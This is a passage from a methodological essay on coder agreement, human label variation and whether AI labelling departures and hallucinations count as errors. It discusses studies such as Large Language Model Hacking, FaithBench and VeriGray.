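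But small coder effects don't guarantee high agreement. Verhelst describes a study from the first round of PISA, the international comparison of school students, in which four raters marked 15 reading items. In each of five countries, the raters' general leniency and its interactions with students and items all explained less than 0.3% of the variance. PISA then let a single rater mark most of the answers. Verhelst points out that the raters could still have differed unsystematically, which those figures would not show.

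A study also can't estimate the effect of something it never varied. Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, gives an invented example of a writing test with several essay prompts and raters. The variance between students is 0.25. The interaction between students and prompts adds 0.15, because some students do better on some topics. The interaction between students and raters adds only 0.04, and the residual is 0.12. With these values, the test's reliability is 0.52 with one prompt and two raters, and 0.59 with two prompts and one rater.

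Now suppose the researcher has data from only one prompt. A student whom that prompt happens to suit looks like a better writer in general, and the 0.15 becomes part of the apparent difference between students. This raises the calculated reliability for two raters from 0.52 to 0.83. In *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects* (2017), Brennan calls this "the problem of one" and warns that larger samples don't solve it. Repeating the study with a different single prompt each time and averaging the results doesn't solve it either.

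Brennan applies the same reasoning to tests whose only rater is an automated scoring engine. The reasoning also applies to a language model that codes texts under one set of instructions. If a researcher gives the model 10,000 texts, the results can show very precisely how well it agrees with people, but not how much its labels depend on the wording of the instructions.

### Rasch models and the Dawid–Skene model

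A many-facet Rasch model, which Michael Linacre developed in the 1980s, puts texts and coders on a common scale. For two categories, its simplest form is:

> log-odds of "threat" = how threatening the text is − how strict the coder is

If a text has a value of 1, a lenient coder with a strictness of −1 has log-odds of 2, or an 88% chance, of choosing "threat". A stricter coder at 1 has log-odds of 0, or a 50% chance. Under this model, the two coders will therefore disagree often, and an analyst can correct for their strictness when estimating how threatening each text is.

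Coders in this model need to be consistent with themselves, but they don't have to be interchangeable. If the strict coder labels the thanks to the dockworkers a threat and the lenient coder does not, the analyst sees a poor fit and can go back to the sentence. The model's weak point is its assumption that all coders are judging the same quality. A coder who thinks of "threat" as any mention of conflict has the wrong concept, and correcting for strictness will not fix that.

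Philip Dawid and Allan Skene took another approach in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), using anaesthetists' assessments of patients as an example. They assumed that each case has one true class, which nobody observes, and that each observer has a fixed probability of mistaking one class for another. They also assumed that, among cases with the same true class, observers make their mistakes independently.

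The method starts with a rough guess at the true classes, such as the share of coders who chose each label. It estimates each coder's error rates from that guess, then uses those rates to improve the guess, giving more weight to coders who seem accurate. It repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing.

The result can differ from the majority's label. Suppose threats and non-threats are equally common. Coder A is right 95% of the time and says "threat", while B and C are each right 70% of the time and say "no threat". The weight for "threat" is 0.95 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.0855, and the weight for "no threat" is 0.05 × 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.0245. The probability that the sentence is a threat is therefore 0.0855 / 0.1100, or 78%.

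This is useful when a text has one correct label and some coders are careless. But the model cannot represent a sentence with two defensible readings, so for the cold winter sentence it can only show uncertainty about which label is true. Coders who often choose the less popular of two defensible readings will appear to have high error rates. If most coders misunderstand an idiom, the method will also tend to treat their reading as correct and count the informed coder as wrong.

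### The case against reliability scores

Some qualitative researchers think the search for agreement is misguided. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, the psychologists behind a widely used approach called thematic analysis, regard the researcher's subjectivity as a resource. In their view, a high kappa after training shows that two people have learned to code the same way, not that their coding is accurate.

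McDonald and colleagues add practical reasons. An ethnographer who has spent four years with a community may understand a remark in the field notes that a second coder can't interpret. Requiring them to agree could restrict the analysis to what an outsider would notice. In grounded theory, a method for building theories from data, codes are an intermediate step that researchers keep revising, so there is little point in checking whether coders agree on them. Rigid expectations of agreement can also push aside the perspectives of marginalised people. When McDonald and colleagues reviewed papers from two major conferences on how people use computers, only about one in nine qualitative papers reported a reliability score.

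Defenders of reliability scores reply that shared rules let other people check a claim. O'Connor and Joffe, in *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research* (2020), argue that testing agreement can make an analysis more systematic and easier to communicate. Suppose a researcher reports that ministers threaten their neighbours more often before elections. A critic who would otherwise have only a different impression of the speeches can use the codebook to recode them, find the disputed sentences and show that the result depends on whether lost fishing rights count as harm.

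McDonald and colleagues see a strong argument for a reliability score when findings depend on how often a code occurs, and they recommend one when several coders apply a fixed set of codes. Most comparisons between models and human coders are of this kind, so the interpretive critique gives little reason to skip the score.

Their advice that binary coding probably needs only one coder seems wrong for the cases discussed here. Choosing between "threat" and "no threat" can take a good deal of interpretation, even though there are only two categories.

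The argument continues. McDonald and Seberger (2026), in *Performing Rigor*, examined 919 publications that cite the 2019 paper and found that researchers often combine interpretive commitments with measurement-based expectations about coding and agreement.

### Human label variation

The need for labelled data led to a similar dispute among language technology researchers. In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued against seven "myths" of annotation, including the beliefs that every example has one correct label, that disagreement is bad and that more detailed guidelines will remove it. They proposed collecting labels from many people and keeping the spread of answers.

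Aroyo and Welty also used the pattern of disagreement to look for its source. A worker who often disagrees with the others may be careless. A sentence that divides workers who usually agree may be unclear, and two labels that workers constantly confuse may overlap in meaning. These comparisons resemble the coder and text effects in generalizability theory. However, a worker who often disagrees with the others could also be the best informed.

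Barbara Plank gave the subject its current name in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022). She preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" suggests that two views can't both hold. She argued that researchers should take the variation into account when they collect data, train models and evaluate them. Artstein similarly recommends using agreement studies to explore patterns in the data, as well as a pass-or-fail test of a coding scheme.

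This argument depends on the differences being more than noise, and there is some evidence that they are. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski asked many people whether one sentence followed from another. The disagreements often persisted with more ratings and different amounts of context. A new group of people tended to divide over the same pairs of sentences, which is evidence of stable differences between texts.

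*Dealing with Disagreements* (2022), by Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues, provides indirect evidence that individual coders label consistently. On tasks such as recognising hate speech and emotion, models trained to predict each person's labels separately did as well as or better than models trained on majority labels. This suggests that individual labels contained patterns the models could learn, though a coder who always misunderstands the same rule would also produce such patterns. Having the same people label the same texts again tests stability more directly, but *Consistency is Key* (2023), by Gavin Abercrombie and colleagues, found that language technology papers rarely report such a test.

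## Why do AI evaluations count a departure from the human label as an error?

The standard test of a language model compares its output with one reference label per text and reports accuracy or kappa, which loses the spread of human labels that Aroyo, Welty and Plank wanted to preserve. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* that such measures combine every kind of mismatch into a single score. According to *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), the same practice is usual in tests of "LLM judges", models that grade other models' output.

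### From several labels to one

Suppose three people label the minister's sentence about the cold winter. Two choose "no threat" and one chooses "threat". The researcher takes a vote, or asks the three to talk it over until they agree, and enters "no threat" as the reference label. The file doesn't record the split. A model that answers "threat" loses a point, just as it would for calling the thanks to the dockworkers a threat, even though one of the three people gave the same answer.

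Human coders would lose points under this rule too. If three coders label 100 sentences and split two to one on 20 of them, one coder is outvoted on each of those 20. Scored against their own majority labels, the coders average 93%. A model with the same score departs from the label on seven sentences, but the score doesn't show how many of those departures, if any, are mistakes.

Some researchers drop the disputed sentences instead of settling on a label for them. That makes the remaining reference labels more trustworthy, but the score then covers only the sentences that people found easy to agree on.

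Accuracy can be high even when a model misses nearly everything of interest, so many researchers prefer a measure called F1. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the model's "threat" labels that match the reference, and recall, the share of the reference threats that the model found. It is low if either one is low. In the routine speeches, the human and the model each marked seven threats and agreed on two. Accuracy was 0.90, but precision, recall and F1 were all 2/7, or about 0.29.

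When F1 is computed against human labels, a sentence that only the model marked is called a "false positive", and one that only the human marked is called a "false negative". Both terms imply that the human label is correct. But F1, like kappa, is the same whichever coder we treat as correct. For the model that marked 60 threats in the crisis speeches, including all 40 of the human's, precision is 0.67, recall is 1.00 and F1 is 0.80. Scoring the human against the model swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged.

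### Questions with a settled answer

Evaluators still have good reason to use this convention. Anyone with the reference labels and the model's output can recompute the score, and evaluators can run the same test on later models. If they instead accepted any label that seemed reasonable to them, the result would depend on how lenient they were. A fluent model can give a plausible reason for nearly any label, so a lenient evaluator might find very few errors.

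Many coding questions also have one right answer. A comment either names a variable or doesn't, and a coder's politics don't change which country's president threatened to close the border. On such questions, a model that departs from a correct reference label has made an error, and there is no variation in human judgment worth preserving.

Haman (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?*, tried to build a test, ContentBench, entirely from questions of this kind. Its first part has 1,000 invented social media posts about academic research, which a model has to sort into sarcastic criticism, sincere criticism, sincere praise, neutral questions and descriptions of a standard procedure. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts. Those two models and Claude Opus 4.1 then labelled each post separately, and Haman kept only the posts that all three labelled the same way. In the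 half of the test that covers all five categories, 500 of 518 candidates passed. Haman then checked every label by hand.

The reference labels therefore come from models, and a person checks them, but the scoring still counts a departure from them as an error. Haman says that the labels are not "objective truth", but argues that a mismatch is more likely to be a model's error than a fault in the reference because the procedure discards borderline posts.

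For some posts, counting a departure from the human label as an error is plainly right. One post gushes over a study whose main result holds up "provided participant 12 remains in the sample". Only 12 of the 59 models tested recognised the sarcasm. The others called the post sincere praise, which would be hard to defend.

But three models can agree because they share a blind spot, just as three foreign coders could all miss the minister's idiom about harvest time. Haman's review is the main protection against this, but Haman reviewed posts that already had labels, which makes mistakes easier to overlook than labelling the posts afresh. Six of the ten highest scorers were also smaller or older relatives of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had written half the posts and voted on all of them. They may be good at the task, but the test can't rule out that they scored well because they share that model's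 tendencies.

The best cheap models agreed with the reference labels on 97% to 99% of the posts. That is strong evidence that they can recognise clear cases, including sarcasm that GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, got wrong. It is little evidence of how they handle sentences like the one about the cold winter, which would probably never have been included in the test.

### How labelling mistakes change a study's findings

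The strongest argument for counting mismatches as errors is that a small number of mistakes can change a study's findings. Researchers usually use the labels to look for patterns across many sentences, such as whether threats become more common before elections.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) points out that even a model with 95% accuracy can badly distort a later analysis if its errors are related to what the researcher is studying. Suppose ministers speak 1,000 sentences before elections and 1,000 at other times, and each set contains 100 threats. A model labels all the threats correctly but also labels 100 harmless sentences as threats, so its accuracy is 95%. If the false alarms are spread evenly, the researcher counts 150 threats in each set and correctly concludes that elections make no difference. If campaign rhetoric causes all 100 false alarms, the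 researcher counts 200 threats before elections and 100 at other times, and wrongly concludes that threats double before elections, even though the model's accuracy is still 95%.

Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) found this kind of pattern in real interviews in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*. They had 2,407 transcripts in which Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh and their Bangladeshi hosts talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of them. The researchers asked ChatGPT and two versions of Llama 2 to apply 19 of the same codes. For many codes, the models' departures from the sociologists' labels were related to characteristics of the parent, such as refugee status, sex, education and income.

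The choice of labels changed the results. According to the sociologists' labels, refugees expressed low educational ambitions for their children more often than hosts did. With ChatGPT's labels, the difference was slightly reversed and no longer statistically significant. ChatGPT also overused most codes, some more than others. The sociologists found secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones, while ChatGPT found them about three times as often.

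These models are now very old, and they coded machine translations of the interviews. There is also some doubt about what the comparison with human labels proves. Ashwin and colleagues recommend small models trained on the sociologists' labels, and the small models showed a related bias on only one of the 19 codes. But such a model can learn the coders' habits along with their concepts, as the neural network did in Reidsma and Carletta's simulation. It will then look unbiased when it is tested against the same coders.

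A correlation with refugee status doesn't prove that a model misread anything. If the codebook left unclear whether some kind of schooling counted as a low ambition, and refugees mentioned that schooling more often, two defensible readings of the codebook would produce the same correlation. The researcher would still have a serious problem, because the finding about refugees would depend on which reading the coder adopted.

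Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often a model's labels change a study's conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies, using 18 models and at least five prompts per task, and collected 13 million labels. They used these labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each analysis once with the human labels and once with a model's labels. They counted the conclusion from the model's labels as wrong if those labels showed an effect that the human labels didn't, failed to show one that the human labels did, or showed it in the opposite direction.

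The risk of a wrong conclusion was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. This risk is the average of how often an effect appeared where there was none and how often a real effect disappeared or changed direction. With GPT-4o's labels, these rates were 26% and 36%. Randomly assigned labels had a risk of 53%, so the smallest models were hardly better than random.

A high score against the human labels did not reliably prevent wrong conclusions. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. For several models and tasks, wrong conclusions were also more likely than if the same number of errors had been random, which suggests that the models' errors had a pattern.

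The 31% figure depends on trusting the human labels. Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the human coders disagreed and treated the remaining labels as free of noise. But more than a third of the tasks had only one human label per text, so disagreement could not be detected in those tasks, and two tasks on politeness had alphas of only 0.26 and 0.38. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that mistakes in the human labels could make the true risk higher or lower.

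Another of their results doesn't depend on the human labels being right. For 68% of the effects in the human data, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect in the opposite direction, and for 96%, at least one produced the same effect as the human labels. Conservative manifestos can't be both more and less right-wing than Labour ones, so some of these models must have been unfit for the purpose, whoever was right about a particular sentence. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) similarly concludes that a researcher who chooses a model also chooses a particular pattern of errors.

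I put less weight on their finding that the risk was unrelated to how well the human coders agreed. Most tasks with a reported alpha had a value of exactly 1 because the disputed texts had been removed, and a correlation is hard to detect when one variable barely varies. The exact percentages are also out of date, since the models were of the GPT-4o and Llama 3 generation.

Human labels can correct some of the error. In the election example, people could label a random sample of the sentences, find that the model's count is about ten percentage points too high before elections, and subtract the difference. Prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning refine this idea, and *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software for such corrections. These corrections work whatever pattern the model's errors follow,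 provided that the researcher chose the sample properly.

Baumann and colleagues found that such corrections greatly reduced false discoveries but could raise, by up to 60 percentage points, the share of real effects that a study missed or reversed. The corrections also move the estimate towards what the human coders would have found if they had coded the whole collection, so if the coders missed the minister's idiom, the corrected estimate will reflect the same error.

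### Could a model replace one of the annotators?

Camporese and colleagues used the convention to test whether a model could take over one person's share of the coding. Four people had each labelled about a quarter of the 263 students' comments on possible security flaws and then reviewed a colleague's quarter. They applied nine yes-or-no codes, including whether a comment named a variable, mentioned a line number, described a possible attack or expressed uncertainty. The researchers deleted one annotator's labels from the spreadsheet, asked a model to fill in the empty cells, and repeated this for each annotator.

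They also tried four prompts, modelled on how human coders learn a codebook. The shortest gave only the names of the codes, and the average kappa across the four models was 0.37. Adding definitions and examples raised it to 0.42. Adding the other annotators' labels lowered it to 0.35. The final prompt also included pairs of similar comments with opposite labels and explained the difference, which only brought kappa back to 0.42.

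Under the final prompt, the average kappa was 0.26 for GPT-5, 0.30 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.53 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.61 for Qwen3-Max. Doubtful comments don't explain the low scores. On comments where the annotator and the reviewer agreed, the averages were almost the same, from 0.25 to 0.60, and they varied a great deal from code to code:

| Code | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Max |
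|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student found no vulnerability | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Names a variable or method | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Mentions a line number | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Student is unsure | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Answer is unclear | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

The human annotators had a kappa of 0.97 with their reviewers, but that isn't a fair standard for the models because the reviewers checked labels already in the spreadsheet. Checking existing labels is much more likely to produce agreement than labelling the comments independently.

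No model's average fell in the band below zero that Camporese and colleagues call "Hallucinate". Their examples of mismatches are more informative than the scale. Some are clearly model errors, such as GPT-5 marking every comment as naming a variable. DeepSeek found a relevant security keyword in "I am not very sure it is a vulnerable line" but not in "I don't think any of the lines are vulnerable", although the two comments share nearly all their important words.

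Other mismatches look more like defensible readings. GPT-5 and Claude sometimes labeled "I would be inclined to think" as a sign that the student was unsure. The human annotators did not, but many careful readers would agree with the models' label.

The codebook was also ambiguous. Its example of a comment that mentions a line number begins "In this line" and contains no number. A coder who took the code's name literally would reject that comment and others like it, and the score would count each rejection as an error.

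The way Camporese and colleagues gave the models the task may also have lowered their scores. They used ordinary chat interfaces and had the models work through a whole spreadsheet. They excluded several models that couldn't return the right number of rows, and Claude first produced a web application that didn't work and only later returned usable lists. Even with the right number of rows, a model could have put a correct label beside the wrong comment. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

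The study supports its main conclusion that these models, used in this way, could not replace a member of this team. A replacement has to apply the codes as the team does, so even a defensible reading is a problem if it differs from the team's. But Camporese and colleagues examined only some of the mismatches and didn't count how many of each kind they found, so we can't infer from their kappas how often the models were wrong about the comments.

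### When a model applies more codes than people do

Van den Berkmortel (2026) interpreted rather similar numbers differently in *Analyzing Nurse Sentiment in a Dutch Regional Newspaper During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Two researchers had coded 317 newspaper articles about nurses and agreed on a codebook. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then applied its ten codes to 31 of the articles. The human analysis used the codes 138 times, GPT-5 181 times and Gemini 183 times. Alpha was 0.487 between the main human researcher and GPT-5, 0.507 between the same researcher and Gemini, and 0.703 between the two humans. Even the last figure is in the range where Krippendorff would draw only tentative conclusions.

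Van den Berkmortel suggests that the models applied a code wherever its idea appeared in a sentence ("semantic presence"), while the people applied it only where the idea mattered to the story ("interpretive significance"). If an article about hospital budgets mentions in passing that the night shift was tired, a model would code the sentence as exhaustion and a person would not. On this account, many of the models' extra codes would be defensible readings.

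A general habit of coding every mention should have raised GPT-5's counts for most codes, but the counts don't fit that idea very well. GPT-5 used the code for exhausted nurses 38 times, against 16 in the human analysis, and the code for better working conditions 28 times, against 11. Those two codes account for 39 of its 43 extra uses. For five of the ten codes, GPT-5's count was the same as the human count or lower.

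Some of the extra codes were simply wrong. Van den Berkmortel reports that GPT-5 applied the code for better working conditions to sentences unrelated to the code's definition. Both models took a hospital spokesperson's remark that the paperwork would need all hands on deck as evidence that nurses were exhausted.

The counts depended on the instructions too. Partway through, the researchers told GPT-5 that not every sentence needed a code, and it began to code less. They then started again and removed the codes that GPT-5 had scored below 0.80 for confidence. They didn't give Gemini the same reminder. If one sentence in a prompt can change how readily a model applies a code, the extra codes may reflect an adjustable threshold more than a different way of reading.

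An even simpler explanation for part of the gap is that a person and a model may divide the text differently. A person might highlight three consecutive sentences about tired nurses as one passage and code it once, while a model codes each sentence separately. The model then has three codes to the person's one, although their interpretations of the passage are the same. Van den Berkmortel concedes that such differences may explain the low alphas more than real disagreement does.

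Compared with the human coders, the models applied some codes more often and usually marked smaller pieces of text. To show that the models followed a different logic, someone would have to judge how many of the extra codes the codebook could justify. The study discusses only a few of them.

An earlier part of the study gives a better reason not to treat every departure from the human analysis as a mistake. When the models developed their own themes from the full set of articles, both made the portrayal of nurses as heroes a separate theme. The main human researcher had deliberately given it less prominence after working on the same material for another project. The articles supported the models' choice, and van den Berkmortel accepts that familiarity with the material may have created a blind spot.

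GPT-5 also clearly hallucinated in the pilot for the coding test. It returned a sentence about continuing other kinds of care that was not in the newspaper, although two sentences there had a similar meaning.

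## Do human graders agree on what counts as a hallucination?

GPT-5's invented newspaper sentence was easy to recognise as a hallucination, because anyone could search the newspaper and see that the sentence wasn't there. Many cases are harder to judge. When people grade a model's writing for hallucinations, their agreement depends on what they check it against and how much inference they allow.

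### Questions with an answer key

Interpretation matters least when each question has one short answer and the graders already have it. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this kind built by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The model gets no documents or search tools and is told to answer only if it is confident.

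A second model then compares each answer with the reference answer. One question asks for the heating value of coke, a fuel made from coal, in million Btu per short ton, and the reference answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it isn't certain, the question counts as not attempted. The firm defines its "hallucination rate" as follows:

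> hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right, which also include those it answered partially or not at all. Because the formula leaves out correct answers, the rate doesn't measure what share of a model's answers are false. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the other 10 wrongly has a rate of 10/10, or 100%. A model that gets 20 right and 20 wrong and declines the other 60 has a rate of 20/80, or 25%, although it gave twice as many wrong answers.

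Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, keeps this formula. The lowest hallucination rates were 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version has 3,000 questions, and the firm's overall index of model ability gives accuracy twice the weight of the hallucination rate.

OpenAI's *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses nearly the same name for a different quantity. Its "rate of hallucination" on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. That rate was 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, which declined 52% of the questions, and 75% for o4-mini, which declined 1%. By Artificial Analysis' formula, the same results would give about 33% and 99%. People could therefore agree about every answer and still report very different hallucination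 rates because they used different formulas.

The correct answers leave little room for disagreement because the firm's question-writing system revises or removes ambiguous questions. For example, it narrowed a question about which case addressed a point of contract law by asking for a Privy Council case from 2020. Graders don't have to interpret passages, though they still have to decide how close an answer must be to count as partially correct. The test also counts every incorrect answer as a hallucination, whether the model invented a number or confused coke with another fuel.

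### FaithBench and the grey area in summaries

Because a summary has no answer key, a grader has to read the source, find the passages relevant to each sentence of the summary, and decide whether they support it.

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, asked 11 people to do this for summaries by ten models. Most of the graders were specialists in detecting hallucinations. The summaries were deliberately difficult, because the researchers chose ones on which automatic hallucination detectors disagreed. The graders marked suspicious passages and put each one in one of three categories:

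- **Unwanted:** a clear hallucination that contradicts the source, or adds something that is neither in the source nor true.
- **Benign:** a clear hallucination that common sense, logic or knowledge of the world supports, so that a reader would accept or even welcome it.
- **Questionable:** a case where the classification may depend on whom you ask.

A summary with no marked passages was "consistent". Otherwise it took the worst label a grader had given to any part of it.

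Bao and colleagues found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.748 for the two clear classes, consistent and unwanted. Alpha was 0.679 when they grouped benign additions with consistent summaries, and 0.58 when they also included questionable cases as a separate class. By Krippendorff's cut-offs, the first two values would allow tentative conclusions and the last would allow none. We would expect this pattern if people agree fairly well about clear cases but not about where the grey area begins. Graders would probably agree more on ordinary summaries, which these values don't describe.

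The reported agreement figures probably don't reflect independent grading. When the graders first worked alone, their agreement was sometimes as low as zero. It rose considerably after they discussed their differences. Discussion can inflate agreement, but it can also correct oversights. Bao and colleagues note that even experienced graders miss hallucinations, and a grader who overlooked a contradiction should change the label once someone points it out.

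The models' rankings depended on which categories counted as hallucinations:

| Model | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39% (1st) | 52% (1st) | 66% (joint 2nd) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44% (2nd) | 54% (2nd) | 62% (1st) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% (3rd) | 56% (3rd) | 67% (4th) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% (4th) | 62% (5th) | 84% (joint 7th) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 52% (5th) | 59% (4th) | 66% (joint 2nd) |

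Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from fourth to seventh because it often added benign material. The percentages work out to 61 summaries per model, so only three summaries separate third place from fifth in the "unwanted only" column. Benign additions had a larger effect, as they were the worst problem in 13 of Claude's summaries and four of Gemini's. These models are long out of date, but the difficulty remains that a reader who wants unfamiliar terms explained might prefer Claude's summaries, while one who wants only what is in the source would not.

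### VeriGray's logical definitions

To apply the label "benign," a grader has to guess what readers would welcome, and to apply "questionable," what other graders would think. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, argue that the definitions of these labels are too vague to apply consistently. Their benchmark, VeriGray, replaces the definitions with logical conditions.

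Let D be the source document, E outside knowledge about the world, and s a sentence in the summary. D ⊨ s means that D implies s, so s must be true if everything in D is true. D ⊭ s means that D doesn't imply s, and ¬s means that s is false. Suppose D is this speech by a minister: "The blockade began in March. If it goes on, we will end the fishing agreement."

| Label | Condition | Invented example |
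|---|---|---|
| Explicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, and D has an equivalent for every event, relation and state in s | "The blockade started in March." |
| Implicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, but some part of s has no such equivalent in D | "The blockade was not over when the minister spoke." |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | "The blockade began in June." |
| Out-Dependent | D ⊭ s, but D and E together imply s | "The fishing agreement dates from 1994," if a treaty archive confirms it |
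| Fabricated | D implies neither s nor ¬s, and D and E together don't imply s | "The minister wrote the speech on a train," if no source supports it |

Two more labels cover the remaining cases. "No-Fact" is for sentences without factual content, such as an offer to provide more detail. "Ambiguous" is for sentences that would get different labels under different plausible readings.

One VeriGray document, a news report about the golfer Jack Nicklaus, says that in 1963 he became the youngest person to wear a green jacket and that he collected his sixth in 1986. A model's summary credits him with winning the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan would probably consider the summary fully supported, because the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, but someone who knows nothing about golf would find no Masters victories in the passage. Ding and colleagues label the summary sentence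 Out-Dependent and cite a web page about the golf club that hosts the tournament.

In another example, the ambiguity comes from grammar. A news report describes a factory originally planned for the Chinese city of Xiamen. Fears of pollution led to an angry backlash in 2007, and the local government moved the project elsewhere. According to the summary, the plant "was relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". If "in 2007" refers to the protests, the report explicitly supports the sentence. If it refers to the relocation, the report doesn't support the date, so the sentence is Fabricated. Ding and colleagues keep both labels and classify the sentence as Ambiguous.

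VeriGray has 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries of FaithBench documents. Some of the summaries come from FaithBench, and newer models, including GPT-5, wrote the rest. The graders found about 74% of the sentences faithful and 15% unfaithful. About 9% were Out-Dependent and fewer than 1% were Ambiguous, so uncertainty came from outside knowledge much more often than from sentences with two meanings.

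How graders treat outside knowledge has a large effect on a model's score. About 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, and another 16% were either Out-Dependent or Ambiguous. A strict grader who counted all three categories as hallucinations would report about 22%. When Ding and colleagues gave GPT-5 their definitions and used it as a grader, it was more lenient. It missed most of the Out-Dependent sentences, usually by classifying them as faithful.

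### Do sharper definitions settle disputes or move them?

VeriGray's definitions settle part of the dispute about the green jacket. The golf fan and the novice can agree that the report doesn't connect the jacket with the Masters and that another source does, even if they disagree about whether the summary is acceptable. Whoever uses the data can then decide whether to accept such additions.

But graders also need to separate knowledge of the world from knowledge of language. Ding and colleagues treat the meanings of words and phrases as part of every document, so understanding them doesn't count as outside knowledge. To a golf fan, though, "wearing the green jacket" may mean winning the Masters, much as "taking the throne" means becoming king. The minister's idiom about harvest time raises the same problem if a summary reports that the minister announced a reprisal. If the idiom is part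 of the language, the speech supports the summary. If it is a local custom that readers have to look up, the summary's sentence is Out-Dependent. Here the definitions only shift the disagreement to what counts as outside knowledge.

Whether a sentence is labelled Out-Dependent or Fabricated also depends on how well the graders search. They used Bing and had to cite a reliable source for anything they labelled Out-Dependent. If they had missed the treaty archive, they would have labelled the sentence about the 1994 agreement Fabricated, even though the speech and the summary were the same.

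Ding and colleagues support their approach by relabelling some cases from FaithBench. In one, the source describes a day with five holes-in-one, which equalled a record from 2002. The summary reports that the golfer Camilo Villegas tied the record by scoring two. One of the four FaithBench graders labelled the sentence benign and two labelled it questionable, but it is wrong, even allowing for outside knowledge or an unusual reading. Graders can therefore label a sentence "questionable" when a closer reading would show that it is a model error.

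Another correction is less convincing. A document about a Russian jet shot down near the Turkish border reports Turkey's claim that the jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace". The summary changes this to Syrian airspace. All the FaithBench graders called the sentence an unwanted hallucination, while Ding and colleagues call it Ambiguous because "its" could have more than one meaning. But Turkey would have had little reason to warn the jet to leave Syria's airspace, so the unanimous graders were probably right. Even with a formal definition of ambiguity, someone must still decide which readings are plausible.

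We can't tell from VeriGray how much the new definitions improve agreement, because Ding and colleagues don't report an agreement coefficient. Two graduate students did the grading, and a second grader reviewed each label instead of grading from scratch. A colleague thanked in the acknowledgements corrected dozens of errors in the labels, so even trained graders with precise definitions made a fair number of mistakes.

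Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, found far more ambiguity than VeriGray did. They call a summary ambiguous if it has several correct interpretations that lead to opposite judgments of its faithfulness. One such summary says Angela Merkel made a statement after "Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". This could mean that Trump commented on both subjects, or that Merkel spoke after Trump's comments on climate change and after Brexit. The source supports only the second interpretation.

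Professional linguists checked 770 sentences from meeting summaries for such problems, and two experts made the final decisions. They judged 131 sentences, or 17%, to be ambiguous. Kappa was about 0.73 for whether a sentence was ambiguous, so people can agree reasonably well on which sentences are open to dispute.

Part of the gap between 17% and VeriGray's figure of under 1% comes from the definitions, though the documents also differ. Koupaee and colleagues count sentences that require an unstated inference as ambiguous. In one of their examples, a boy's parents rescued him from a pit, and the summary adds that they "jumped in". Under VeriGray's rules, this would probably be Fabricated, since the parents could have used a rope. Only 29% of the ambiguous sentences were ambiguous because of meaning or grammar, but that is still about 5% of all sentences.

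Koupaee and colleagues also tried to detect ambiguity automatically. They had half of a group of AI agents argue that a summary was faithful and the other half argue that it wasn't. Another model then called the summary ambiguous if both sides had sound arguments. This method had a balanced accuracy of 71%, compared with 59% for a model given only a list of the types of ambiguity and 50% for random guessing. That is accurate enough to help find sentences worth a second look, but not to decide which ones should not count as errors.

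### Who was wrong when a model disputed the label?

Two research teams asked people to re-examine existing benchmark labels that conflicted with model outputs. Their results give some idea of how often an apparent model error is a mistake in the reference label or a defensible reading.

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, each with a document, a statement and a label for whether the document supported the statement. Four models checked the examples, and in about 40% of cases at least one model disagreed with the label. Three AI judges then examined the dissenting model's explanation for completeness, logic and soundness. Seo and colleagues kept only the 344 examples whose explanations passed all three checks.

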